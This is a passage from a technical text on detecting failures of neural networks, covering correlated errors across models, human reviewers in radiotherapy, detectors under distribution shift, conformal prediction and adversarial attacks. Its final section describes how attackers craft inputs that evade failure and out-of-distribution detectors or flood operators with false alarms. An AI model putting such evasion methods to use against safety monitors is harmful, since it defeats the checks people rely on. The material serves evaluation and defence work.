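| SSD, a different design | 15.3% | 12% |
| RT-DETR, a different design | 9.6% | 18% |
| FCOS, a different design | 7.8% | 19% |

RT-DETR was only slightly more accurate than YOLOv8n on its own, so most of its benefit probably came from making different errors. However, a different design does not guarantee a large benefit. SSD, the least accurate of the five models in the main comparison, helped hardly more than another YOLO network. Diversity also leads to more alarms, as the last column shows. A comparison with FCOS would raise an alarm for about one object in five, which is far too often for a car to brake each time.

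The second camera did poorly partly because of how Nagao and Machida set up the test. They scored every camera on the objects visible from the centre, even though other objects could hide some of those from a camera further to the side. We can infer little from their result about how well a better-placed second camera, or radar, would do.

Large language models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. On that leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base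 architecture raised it by about 8.

More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Accurate models fail mostly on hard questions, which may explain part of the trend. A different supplier is therefore weak evidence that two models will fail differently, and a team needs to measure their shared errors on its own task.

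### Different sensors

Two networks that receive the same image share every defect in it. If glare hides the first digit of a sign, neither network has the information to read that digit. A separate sensor can remove this common cause. The errors of two channels can even be negatively correlated if each works best where the other is weak, as Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 by extending Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs developed by different methods.

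Gottschalk and colleagues imitated separate sensors by showing five networks the same three-dimensional digit, each from a different angle. The average correlation between the networks' errors was 0.24, compared with 0.67 for five networks that received identical images of letters. If each network had an error rate of 1%, a correlation of 0.24 would still mean that when one network is wrong, another is also wrong about a quarter of the time.

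*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) offers a way to express the benefit:

redundancy effectiveness = gain from majority voting ÷ gain expected if failures were independent

In the experiment with digits, the average network was right 75% of the time, and a majority vote of the five networks was right 82% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have been right 90% of the time, so voting produced about half of the possible gain. For the letters, voting raised accuracy only from 91% to 92%, compared with 99% if the errors had been independent. Even allowing for rounding, that is at most a quarter of the possible gain.

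These "sensors" were only different projections of the same clean data. A camera and a radar differ much more, since darkness affects the camera and not the radar. But they can only be checked against each other on things both can detect. Radar can confirm that an object is on the road, but it can't check the camera's reading of a speed-limit sign because it can't read the number. If a single network combines the raw data from all sensors into one output, there are also no separate outputs to compare.

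Redundancy is attractive partly because it could reduce the amount of testing. A team needs three million error-free images to show that a single channel's error rate is below one in a million. If two channels were independent, each would need an error rate of only one in 1,000, which takes a few thousand images to show. With a correlation of just 0.01, however, their joint error rate would be 11 in a million. The correlation would have to be about 0.001 or less, and Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing this would take about 2.7 million images even if the true correlation were zero, almost as many as a single channel would need.

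### Two networks outlining organs

A radiotherapy study directly measured how well a comparison detects errors. Before treatment, clinicians outline the tumour and nearby organs on a CT scan so that the beams hit the tumour and spare the organs. Neural networks now draw many of these outlines, or contours. Rhee, Anakwenze Akinfenwa and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic contouring QA method using a deep learning–based autocontouring system*, checked them with a second network trained on separate data. Their check raised an alarm if too little of the two contours' surfaces lay within 2 millimetres of each other. The last column shows the false alarms after they moved the threshold to miss only about 5% of bad contours.

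| Structure | Missed-failure rate at best accuracy | False-alarm rate at best accuracy | False-alarm rate when missing about 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 10% | 1% | 3% |
| Rectum | 14% | 3% | 28% |
| Bladder | 21% | 3% | 28% |
| Uterus and cervix | 21% | 6% | 19% |
| Pelvic lymph node target | 22% | 3% | 41% |
| Para-aortic lymph nodes | 32% | 5% | 54% |

The comparison works well for kidneys, which have a clear edge, and much less well for lymph node regions. The results are probably too favourable. Real failures were rare, so doctors drew many of the bad contours by hand to imitate errors. The second network was also trained on 49 of the 87 scans, and all its contours for those scans were acceptable, so the two channels could not fail together on them.

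### People as a second channel

A person who checks a network's output is also a detection channel, and often the one that the detectability rating depends on most. A driver has seconds to notice a wrong speed limit, while a clinician can study a contour for minutes before treatment. But the clinician usually sees the network's answer first, which makes the two channels dependent because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny.

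In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Estimates of how well reviewers detect a machine's errors should therefore come from cases in which its output is wrong, not from the reviewers' ordinary accuracy.

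In *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, Guberina, Khouya and colleagues similarly found that the accuracy of contours after a physician's corrections depended strongly on the accuracy of the AI's original. *ESR Essentials*, a guide for radiologists, suggests that reviewers may be relying too much on a model if its measured overlap score keeps rising while they spend less time on corrections.

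Reviewers miss many errors even without a misleading suggestion. Medical physicists routinely check treatment plans, and *Development and validation of a checklist* cites two studies in which they detected 67% and 63% of errors. *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores* cites an analysis of recorded incidents in which they detected 38%, and equates this with D = 10. The 67% and 63% rates would also be rated 10 on the medical scale from the first section, where the worst rating begins at 20% undetected. More diligent reviewers would still miss many errors, because according to *Combining automatic plan integrity check (APIC) with standard plan document*, even a perfectly performed check is only about 60% effective.

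Combining different checks catches more errors. In the study where physics review caught 63% of errors, adding checks by physicians and therapists and dose measurements raised the share to 97%. The added checks must have caught about nine in ten of the errors that the physicists missed, so the checks were far from identical in what they detected.

Human reviewers also face the trade-off between missed failures and false alarms. Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, gave five physicists 20 automatically generated prostate plans. Some had the wrong safety margin around the target, simulating a mistake by the user rather than by a network. Two physicists did not check the margins and missed every error. The other three caught them all but also flagged 37%, 69% and 87% of the correct plans. Reference outlines meant to help them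 made no difference. Court and colleagues conclude that physics review can't reliably catch this error, and propose default margins and alerts at entry.

### Detection ratings that rely on a clinician

*Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) found 62 published risk analyses, three quarters of which used FMEA. Contouring and treatment planning accounted for a quarter of the high-risk failure modes. The detectability (D) ratings in such analyses often depend on a judgement of how likely staff are to notice a failure.

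Kisling, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment*, describe this process unusually openly. They analysed an early version of the Radiation Planning Assistant, a tool that plans treatments automatically. They based O for algorithm failures on tests with about 500 CT scans, while three physicists agreed on a value for D. They then added automatic and manual checks. They assumed that a check they judged very effective would leave 20% of the previously undetected failures still undetected, a moderately effective one 50%, and a somewhat effective one 80%. The median D fell from 5 to 3, but no experiment had measured those percentages.

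The highest-ranked failure was a wrongly located isocentre, the point at which the beams aim. Two different algorithms searched for it, but wires on the patient's skin could interfere with the comparison, so the detectability rating (D) improved only from 8 to 5. A physician's failure to review the plan thoroughly kept a D of 10, because no added check could reveal it. Many other ratings are based on the assumption that this review takes place.

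Experience only partly improves these estimates. *Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis* (Wegener, Käthner and colleagues, 2024) repeated an FMEA after a year of using a system that redraws contours at each treatment session. In 400 sessions, staff recorded 24 cases in which the software's target contour was inadequate. Incorrect software-generated targets, previously outside the top 20 risks, moved up to 19th. Incorrect edits by the reviewer ranked higher, at 15th. The log contains only errors that someone noticed, so it can justify a higher occurrence rating (O) but can't show how many errors the reviewers missed.

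Familiarity can also lower ratings without new evidence about detection. *Failure modes and effects analysis for clinical implementation of online adaptive radiotherapy* reports that centres with little experience often rated many failures high-risk, while established programmes tended to rate the same failures moderate or low.

In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023) tested such assumptions by hiding errors in the work that reviewers received. An FMEA of a later version of the Radiation Planning Assistant had given D = 5 to the approval of a contour with missing slices and D = 6 to a wrong automatic target contour. On the scale commonly used in radiotherapy, these ratings mean that about 2% and 5% of failures go undetected.

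The first physicist caught one of two contour errors before a software fault stopped the test. The test restarted with five patients and one error, a target contour with ten slices deleted, and every physicist missed it. The gap was visible to anyone scrolling through the scan, and the software was designed to warn about large edits. One error and a handful of reviewers are too few to establish a miss rate, but it would be very surprising for every physicist to miss the error if people overlooked only 2% of such errors.

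Reviewers did better at other steps. Doctors in training caught 75% of the errors in prescription forms, and a new group using a clearer layout caught all of them. Four of five therapists caught every faulty CT scan. The fifth pointed out all the faults aloud but was distracted and approved the scans anyway, so the errors would have continued into planning.

Nealon and colleagues decided not to count the physicists' step as a check on contours. They now require the radiation oncologist to review contour quality thoroughly before approving the final plan. The detection rating therefore depends on the oncologist, but the experiment did not test how well oncologists spot the missing slices.

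## How detectors perform when conditions change

Suppose the sign reader's earlier figures, 200 errors in 10,000 readings and 80 silent failures, come from photographs taken in summer. In winter, dirt and snow raise the number of errors to 500. If the monitor still misses 40% of errors, silent failures rise to 200. If the dirt also makes wrong readings more confident, so that the monitor misses 60%, silent failures rise to 300.

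A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Some shifts introduce foreign classes, which OOD detectors look for. Other shifts change only the images and keep the same list of classes. Corruption degrades the images, as when rain blurs a 30 sign. A new site or sensor changes their general look, as when the car maker switches cameras. A new variant is an unfamiliar form of a known class, such as a 30 on an electronic display.

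### Calibration under corruption

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under distribution shift. They tested networks on 80 corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images, using 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths. The table gives the median expected calibration error (ECE) across these versions and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions reached or exceeded.

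| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling worked well on clean and mildly corrupted images but much less well on strongly corrupted ones, because engineers choose the temperature on clean images. On a dataset of ad clicks with some of the input values scrambled, it made calibration worse, raising the median expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.097 to 0.113.

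Ensembles did best on the photographs. Networks with twice as many filters did no better than ordinary ones under medium or strong corruption, so the ensembles' advantage there probably did not come from size alone. This qualifies Abe and colleagues' finding that one larger network can match an ensemble.

Even an ensemble can be badly overconfident. If an ECE of 0.110 consists entirely of overconfidence, the ensemble makes about 1,100 more errors per 10,000 images than its confidence implies. A team that estimates silent failures from the confidence of accepted answers would underestimate them by a similar margin. However, the number of errors a monitor misses depends on how well its scores rank errors against correct answers, which ECE doesn't measure.

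### FD-Shifts

FD-Shifts, a benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues, measures that ranking under many kinds of shift. It brings together four research fields that all aim to detect a classifier's failures: misclassification detection, selective classification, uncertainty estimation and OOD detection. Researchers in each field had tested their methods separately, using their own metrics and baselines. For example, nobody had compared ConfidNet with Deep Gamblers, although the two have much in common.

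The benchmark covers softmax confidence, softmax entropy, the highest class score before softmax, several scores from Monte Carlo dropout, ConfidNet, Deep Gamblers, a learned confidence score by DeVries and Taylor, and the Mahalanobis distance. Jaeger and colleagues ran most of these on convolutional networks and some on a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The six image collections include corrupted photographs, tissue slides from new hospitals, unfamiliar subtypes of everyday objects, and entirely new classes.

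No method beat the softmax baselines across the whole range of conditions. Softmax confidence, plain or averaged over dropout passes, was best or close to best on ordinary images and on every kind of shift except new classes. OOD detectors did best on images very unlike the training data, but they lost that lead when the classes stayed the same. Deep Gamblers' abstention score had the best AURC on familiar tissue slides, 0.4% against 1.0% for softmax, but did worse than softmax at new hospitals, 21.8% against 14.3%. A team comparing the two on its existing slides would therefore have chosen Deep Gamblers, the less reliable method at new hospitals.

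The benchmark uses AURC because some detectors change the classifier they monitor. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, ConfidNet ranked errors better than dropout-averaged softmax, with an AUROC of 0.878 against 0.866. But dropout raised the classifier's accuracy from 72.8% to 75.0% and had a better AURC, 8.1% against ConfidNet's 8.9%.

Accuracy and AUROC have to be read separately to see what happens to the detector itself. The table lists both for softmax confidence on the convolutional networks, with the value before the shift first. The last two columns are estimates based on the bell-curve assumption, with a new threshold for each condition to keep false alarms at 20%.

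| Images and shift | Wrong answers | AUROC | Missed failures | Silent failures per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 5.7% → 27.2% | 0.937 → 0.865 | 9% → 24% | 50 → 640 |
| Tissue slides, new hospital | 6.0% → 26.1% | 0.892 → 0.712 | 18% → 52% | 110 → 1,360 |
| Everyday objects, new sub-kinds | 7.3% → 36.4% | 0.938 → 0.780 | 9% → 40% | 70 → 1,460 |
| Wildlife cameras, new locations | 23.8% → 26.8% | 0.891 → 0.903 | 18% → 16% | 440 → 430 |

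In the first three rows, errors became more frequent and the detector missed a larger share of them. For everyday objects, there were five times as many errors and the missed-failure rate more than quadrupled, so there were over 20 times as many silent failures. In the worksheet, the shift would worsen both the frequency and the monitoring rating. For the wildlife cameras, however, accuracy fell by only three percentage points at the new locations, and the detector performed about as well as before.

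Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding errors, unrelated to the images, can make softmax scores worse at detecting failures. When one class score is far above the rest, the computer rounds its probability to exactly 1, so all such answers tie. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, this lowered the vision transformer's AUROC from 0.949 to 0.859 with the usual 32-bit numbers and to 0.693 with 16-bit numbers. Engineers who save memory by storing scores at low precision can therefore make a good detector much worse. Using 64-bit numbers or dividing the class scores by a temperature before applying softmax fixes the problem.

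### Medical images

Bungert and colleagues applied the same approach to four medical and biological tasks. Their table of AURC values (in percent, lower is better) includes these results for softmax confidence and for softmax averaged over dropout passes.

| Images | Score | No shift | Corruption | New site or batch | New variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Softmax | 15.3 | 18.6 | 23.1 | – |
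| | With dropout | 14.9 | 17.9 | 22.1 | – |
| Skin lesions | Softmax | 0.544 | 0.913 | 0.799 | 49.3 |
| | With dropout | 0.544 | 0.913 | 0.799 | 49.3 |
| Cells under a microscope | Softmax | 13.3 | 55.6 | 32.4 | – |
| | With dropout | 12.6 | 56.5 | 31.8 | – |
| Lung nodules | Softmax | 6.69 | 8.18 | – | 12.1 |
| | With dropout | 5.80 | 7.13 | – | 11.5 |

Dropout gave the best results overall, but the gains were small. It made no difference on skin lesions and did slightly worse than plain softmax on corrupted cell images. Bungert and colleagues concluded that none of the methods could reliably prevent silent failures.

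The skin classifier performed well on corrupted images and images from new clinics, but very poorly on lesion types missing from its training data. Many of the new benign lesions had rough skin and irregular shapes, like the malignant lesions in the training data. The network's features therefore pointed to the wrong class, as they do when dirt makes a 30 sign look like an 80. Testing only blur, noise and a second clinic would not have revealed this problem.

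An AURC of 49.3% doesn't show how much of the poor result came from the detector and how much from the classifier. Random scores would give this value if the classifier were wrong on 49.3% of the new lesions, but so would a perfect ranking if it were wrong on about 81%, or the worst possible ranking if it were wrong on only 18%. Knowing the accuracy or the AUROC would separate the two effects, as it does for the tissue slides in FD-Shifts, where both the classifier and the detector got worse.

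The averages also hide opposite results within one kind of shift. The score by DeVries and Taylor performed best on skin images from one clinic but fell behind on images from another. Dropout made detection worse on darkened X-rays and better on brightened ones. Good performance at one new hospital is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work well at another.

*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* removes much of the classifier's influence by rescaling AURC so that 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is a random one:

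normalised AURC = excess AURC ÷ excess AURC of random scores

Across 84 ImageNet classifiers, this measure got worse in step with accuracy on a newly collected set of similar photographs. The more accurate classifiers also tended to rank their errors better. If that holds for the sign reader, making the network more robust to dirt may improve its monitor as much as a new confidence score would.

### Larger pretrained models

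Many networks now start from a large model trained on a huge collection of images. The transformer in FD-Shifts shows that this helps more under some changes than others. On CIFAR-10, corrupting the images lowered its detector's AUROC only slightly, from 0.949 to 0.928. On unfamiliar sub-kinds of everyday objects, the AUROC fell from 0.943 to 0.782, almost the same as the convolutional network's. The transformer still had fewer silent failures there, because it was wrong on 24% of the images, compared with 36% for the convolutional network.

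The most encouraging results concern calibration. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models for eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as new mammography scanners, tissue stains and patient populations. Models fine-tuned from large pretrained ones were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, before and after the shift. Ensembles of three models improved calibration further, especially when the team applied temperature scaling to each member before averaging.

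For a single model, the best remedy was to add about one unrelated picture of a texture for every ten calibration images. This improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks, including the medical ones, but often worsened it on familiar images. In ensembles, the extra pictures often did harm.

Results on satellite images are much worse. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, most of them large pretrained networks that turn an image into features. They left each encoder unchanged, trained a small classifier on its features, and then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images.

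| Condition | Average accuracy | Excess AURC | Normalised AURC (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 0.038 | 0.26 |
| Medium cloud | 34% | 0.187 | 0.51 |
| Heaviest cloud | 15% | 0.201 | 0.71 |

The last column, calculated from the averages in the other two, suggests that the detector lost most of its advantage over random ranking. Lehmann and colleagues also found that withholding the least confident 10% of answers no longer improved accuracy under heavy cloud. This is partly because, at 15% accuracy, even a perfect detector would gain less than two percentage points by withholding that many answers. For the most overconfident encoders, however, withholding answers lowered accuracy, which means the withheld answers were right more often than the ones kept.

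Pretraining on satellite images made the problem worse. Those encoders' features changed less when cloud covered the scene, and their confidence hardly changed. About 14% of their test answers were wrong and highly confident on images whose features had changed more than usual, compared with 6% for encoders pretrained on everyday photographs. Lehmann and colleagues treat the link between features that change little and overconfidence as a hypothesis, and one encoder with such features was the least overconfident of all.

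Temperature scaling barely changed the calibration error of the satellite encoders under medium cloud (0.403, compared with 0.400 without it). Ensembles helped somewhat at that level, but with one encoder they made calibration worse under the heaviest cloud. Each ensemble consisted of several small classifiers on the same encoder, so all its members received the same misleading features. Roschewitz and colleagues combined separately trained networks, whose predictions can differ more. They also studied milder, naturally occurring shifts, such as ordinary changes of scanner, so their results don't contradict these and can't support a claim about thick cloud or heavy snow.

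### Thresholds set on old data

AUROC compares scores within one set of images, but the car applies a threshold that engineers chose earlier using other images. Suppose the suspicion scores of right and wrong readings follow two bell curves with means 2 units apart, each with a standard deviation of 1. The engineers set the threshold for 5% false alarms. New conditions then move all scores up or down by half a unit.

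| Conditions | AUROC | False-alarm rate | Missed-failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old data | 0.92 | 5% | 36% |
| All readings look more suspect | 0.92 | 13% | 20% |
| All readings look less suspect | 0.92 | 1.6% | 56% |

The ranking is equally good in all three rows, so AUROC does not reflect the change. Overconfidence produces the dangerous case in the last row. Drivers would see fewer false alarms and might think the monitor had improved.

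Geifman and El-Yaniv's guaranteed limit on selective risk has the same weakness. Jaeger and colleagues used it to set a 15% limit for ConfidNet on CIFAR-100, and the guarantee held on ordinary test images but failed on corrupted ones. *SIEVES* (2026), which scores answers to questions about images, applied one fixed threshold to five new datasets. The scores transferred in many settings, but the results did not show that the error rate would stay under control.

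A suitable confidence threshold often exists but is hard to find. In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, a ResNet-50 was right on 80.8% of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 58.9% of moderately corrupted ones. It could regain its original accuracy on the corrupted images by accepting only the 52% on which it was most confident. Rescaling the class scores, with settings chosen on clean images, raised that share to 59% at the same accuracy. *ShadowTransfer* (2026) reports a similar recovery for networks that find shadows in aerial images of a city that was not in their training data. But a team needs labelled images from the new conditions to confirm that a threshold is strict enough, and it won't have them when, for example, a car first drives in snow.

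### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of possible classes and guarantees how often the set contains the true one. The literature calls this frequency "coverage"; here it is the inclusion rate. For the sign reader and a target of 95%, the procedure is:

1. Run the network on 99 labelled images that played no part in training.
2. For each image, compute 1 minus the probability of the true class.
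3. Sort these values and take the 95th smallest as the limit.
4. For a new image, include every class for which 1 minus its probability is no higher than the limit.

If the limit is 0.96, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.04. The misread 30 sign got 0.947 for "80" and 0.047 for "30", so its set is "80 or 30". The car can treat any set with more than one class as an alarm.

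The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every order of the 99 old images and the new one is equally likely. Images drawn independently from one distribution are exchangeable. The new image's value is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. This holds even if the network is inaccurate or poorly calibrated.

The argument also doesn't limit the missed-failure rate. A network that is right 98% of the time meets a 95% target even if every set contains only its top class. The car then gets no alarms, so it misses every error. Like the limit on selective risk, the guarantee holds only on average and may not hold for dirty signs.

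When conditions change, the new image is no longer exchangeable with the old ones. If dirt lowers the probability of "30" from 0.047 to 0.030, the set shrinks to "80" and the failure is silent. The loss has a limit:

inclusion rate ≥ target − total variation distance

The total variation distance is the largest change in any event's probability between the old and new conditions. If a fifth of winter images are of a kind that never occurs in summer and the rest are unchanged, the distance is 0.2 and the guarantee falls from 95% to 75%. *C-GRPO* (2026), which develops a bound of this type for language models, found inclusion rates well above the theoretical minimum even on much harder questions. Still, a team can't calculate the minimum without knowing how different next winter's images will be.

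Real changes in conditions can severely reduce performance. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studied models for tabular data during the COVID-19 pandemic, with a target inclusion rate of 90%. Inclusion rates ranged from 83.6% to 99.9% on validation data and from 12% to 100% on later data. The validation results did not indicate which models would fail.

An adaptive version restored the average rate in that study, but its sets became much less informative. Such methods enlarge the sets after the true class falls outside them, so they need the true class soon after each prediction. A hospital may get it from a biopsy, but a car that misreads a sign usually gets no correction.

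Some changes are easier to handle, such as a change in how common each known kind of image is. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested a vision transformer on 100 different mixtures of 26 kinds of images. Standard conformal prediction missed the 95% target for many mixtures, while an adaptive version met it for most without being told which kind each image was. The adaptive version could help the sign reader when dirty signs become more common, if the team has already collected images of them.

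### Detecting the change

If no threshold is safe in all conditions, the car or its maker has to detect when conditions have changed. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) recommends statistical tests that compare the features of recent images with those of older ones. The maker can then give more weight to old labelled images that resemble the recent ones, or adapt the network.

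*Available Guardrails* (2026) shows that correcting a detector for changed conditions can leave more requests unanswered. In one test, requests that the system could not handle rose to 30% of the total. With the old threshold, only 75.3% of accepted answers were right. Exact reweighting raised this to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests.

Reweighting can't help when the inputs look the same and only the right answers have changed, as when a country gives an existing road sign a new meaning. When 5% of outcomes changed, recalibrating with new labels restored accuracy among accepted answers to 91.3%, but the acceptance rate roughly halved. When 10% changed, the recalibrated system stopped answering. With 2,000 test cases, monitoring detected a 2.5% change only 11.3% of the time.

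A test that needs hundreds of signs is also too slow to justify a better monitoring rating (M) for the first misreadings after a change. The maker can still use its results to decide when to restrict the function or collect new training images. The car can respond faster by using information from outside the network. Its wipers, thermometer and position can reveal rain, frost or a border crossing before the next sign appears, though none of them would reveal a new typeface.

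## Detectors facing a deliberate attacker

Snow makes misread signs more common in general, but an attacker who wants cars to speed can target the signs on which the detector fails. A missed-failure rate is an average over the failures in a test set, whereas an attacker needs only one failure that the detector accepts.

Suppose a detector misses just 1% of the sign reader's errors. An attacker who owns the same model of car can try out altered signs in private. If 300 of them cause a wrong reading, and the detector has an independent 1% chance of missing each one, then

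probability that at least one passes = 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%

The attacker puts up only a sign that got past the detector, so the missed-failure rate for that sign is 100%. A detection rating (D) or monitoring rating (M) based on accidental errors therefore doesn't apply to inputs that someone has chosen deliberately.

### What the attacker wants and knows

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a network misclassifies it. For images, researchers often limit how much each colour value may change. A limit of 4/255 lets each value change by at most 4 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, which people can hardly see.

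Robustness means little without a threat model. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* explains that a threat model states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) distinguish three levels of knowledge. The attacker may be unaware of the detector, may know how it was built but not its parameters, or may know everything about it.

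An attacker may want to cause false alarms rather than silent failures. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) distinguishes overconfidence attacks, which make a system trust wrong outputs, from underconfidence attacks, which make all outputs look unreliable until operators disregard them. For example, a driver who gets an alarm at every traffic sign will probably switch the function off.

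An attacker can also corrupt a classifier's confidence without changing its answers. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) did this to ImageNet classifiers in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*. Very small changes to the image were enough, because the image doesn't have to cross a boundary between classes. If such an attack lifted all 200 of the sign reader's wrong readings above the confidence threshold, silent failures would rise from 80 to 200 while accuracy stayed at 98%, so a team that tracks only accuracy wouldn't notice. The attack requires the true labels, as Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) point out in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, but an attacker can get those by looking at the road signs.

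### Adaptive evaluation

In an adaptive evaluation, the testers know the detector and search for inputs that the network gets wrong and the detector accepts. According to *Learning to Verify* (2026), testers in a credible evaluation attack each detector directly, check that the changes stay within the stated limit and report how often the attack succeeds. Otherwise, a weak attack can make a poor detector look good.

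Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors in 2017 and evaded all of them. One detector, a network with an extra class for adversarial examples, caught 98.5% of altered handwritten digits when the attack was not designed to evade it. When the attack was designed to evade it, every attempt succeeded, and the changes to the images were only about 10% larger than those needed against an unprotected network.

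The detector based on dropout uncertainty was the hardest to evade. It caught 75% of altered digits and 95% of altered CIFAR-10 photographs when the attack was not designed to evade it, and it still caught 60% in Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attempt. Stopping there would have overstated the detector's strength, because a better attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, that attack needed changes about five times as large as before, but people still could not see them.

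By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive evaluation. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) nevertheless circumvented all thirteen defences they examined, including several detectors. Many of the original testers had reused an attack designed for another defence. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive evaluation, because each defence needs its own attack. This is a problem for the D scale, which gives better ratings to proven test methods, because a test that exposed one detector's weaknesses may miss those of the next.

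### Uncertainty and OOD detectors in 2025 and 2026

Defences have not improved much. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) finds none that satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness. Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, withstands adaptive evaluation, but it scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary images and doesn't protect against other kinds of change.

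A detector can combine several signals so that an attacker has to fool them all. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines an energy score, a measure of how close the image is to a class boundary, and a check that the prediction survives flipping and cropping. Against attacks not designed to fool the detector, it had the best average AUROC of the methods compared. Gursoy and Mansard then tested it against an attacker with full knowledge, with changes of at most 4/255 and a threshold set for 5% false alarms. The table gives the share of images that the network misclassified and the detector accepted.

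| Network | Attacker ignores the detector | Attacker knows the detector |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 86.5% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 99.3% |

Swin-T looked safest in the first test but was the easiest to fool in the second, so a team could not have used the first test to choose a network. The first test's results also depend on the choice of attack. Across a wider set of standard attacks that ignored the detector, TriScore flagged only 6% to 13% of the altered images, compared with the 5% of normal images it flags by mistake.

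The images designed to fool TriScore also passed five standard detectors, including softmax confidence and energy, at least 99% of the time. Adding one of these detectors as a second check would have caught almost none of them. Gursoy and Mansard state that TriScore is not robust to an attacker who knows the method.

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, studied attacks that make foreign images look familiar. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, the AUROC of softmax confidence fell to 0.038 and that of energy to 0.032. Values this far below 0.5 mean that the detectors almost always rated an attacked foreign image as more familiar than a genuine one. The paper's defence scores 25 noisy copies of each image, takes the median and rewards stable scores. This raised the AUROC to between 0.51 and 0.59, depending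 on the underlying score. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC stayed below 0.5 even with the defence.

The defence also makes detection worse when nobody is attacking. The table shows its AUROC on CIFAR-10 with one underlying score and different amounts of noise, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Standard deviation of the noise | No attack | Attack of up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.912 | 0.189 |
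| 0.05 | 0.896 | 0.439 |
| 0.1 | 0.847 | 0.543 |
| 0.25 | 0.588 | 0.505 |

Under the bell-curve assumption, even the best result under attack, 0.543, means missing about 93% of attacked foreign images at a 5% false-alarm rate. The true miss rate may be higher, because the main tests attacked the underlying score rather than the complete detector. Stoica and colleagues also attacked the complete detector and found that attack weaker, but the dropout case shows that one failed attack is weak evidence of a detector's robustness.

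An attacker can also manipulate uncertainty estimates. Arce and colleagues trained a small Bayesian network, which represents its weights as probability distributions, to read handwritten digits. The network was normally more uncertain about letters than about digits. Small changes to the images nearly eliminated this difference and made the network's least uncertain answers much less accurate. Making the network uncertain about digits was easier than making it confident about letters, so in this case an attacker could cause false alarms more easily than silent failures.

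### Why robust detection implies robust classification

Detecting an altered image seems easier than classifying it correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the difference is smaller than it seems. A system with a detector is robust up to a distance ε if it reads the original image correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either reads it correctly or rejects it. From any such system one can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust up to ε ÷ 2:

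1. Run the system on the image. If it accepts, use its answer.
2. If it rejects, search all images within ε ÷ 2 of this one for an image that it accepts, and use the answer for that image.

Suppose an attacker has altered a 30 sign by at most ε ÷ 2. The search in step 2 always finds an accepted image, because the original is within ε ÷ 2 of the altered one and the system accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε ÷ 2 + ε ÷ 2 = ε from the original. The system reads every accepted image within that distance correctly, so the answer is 30.

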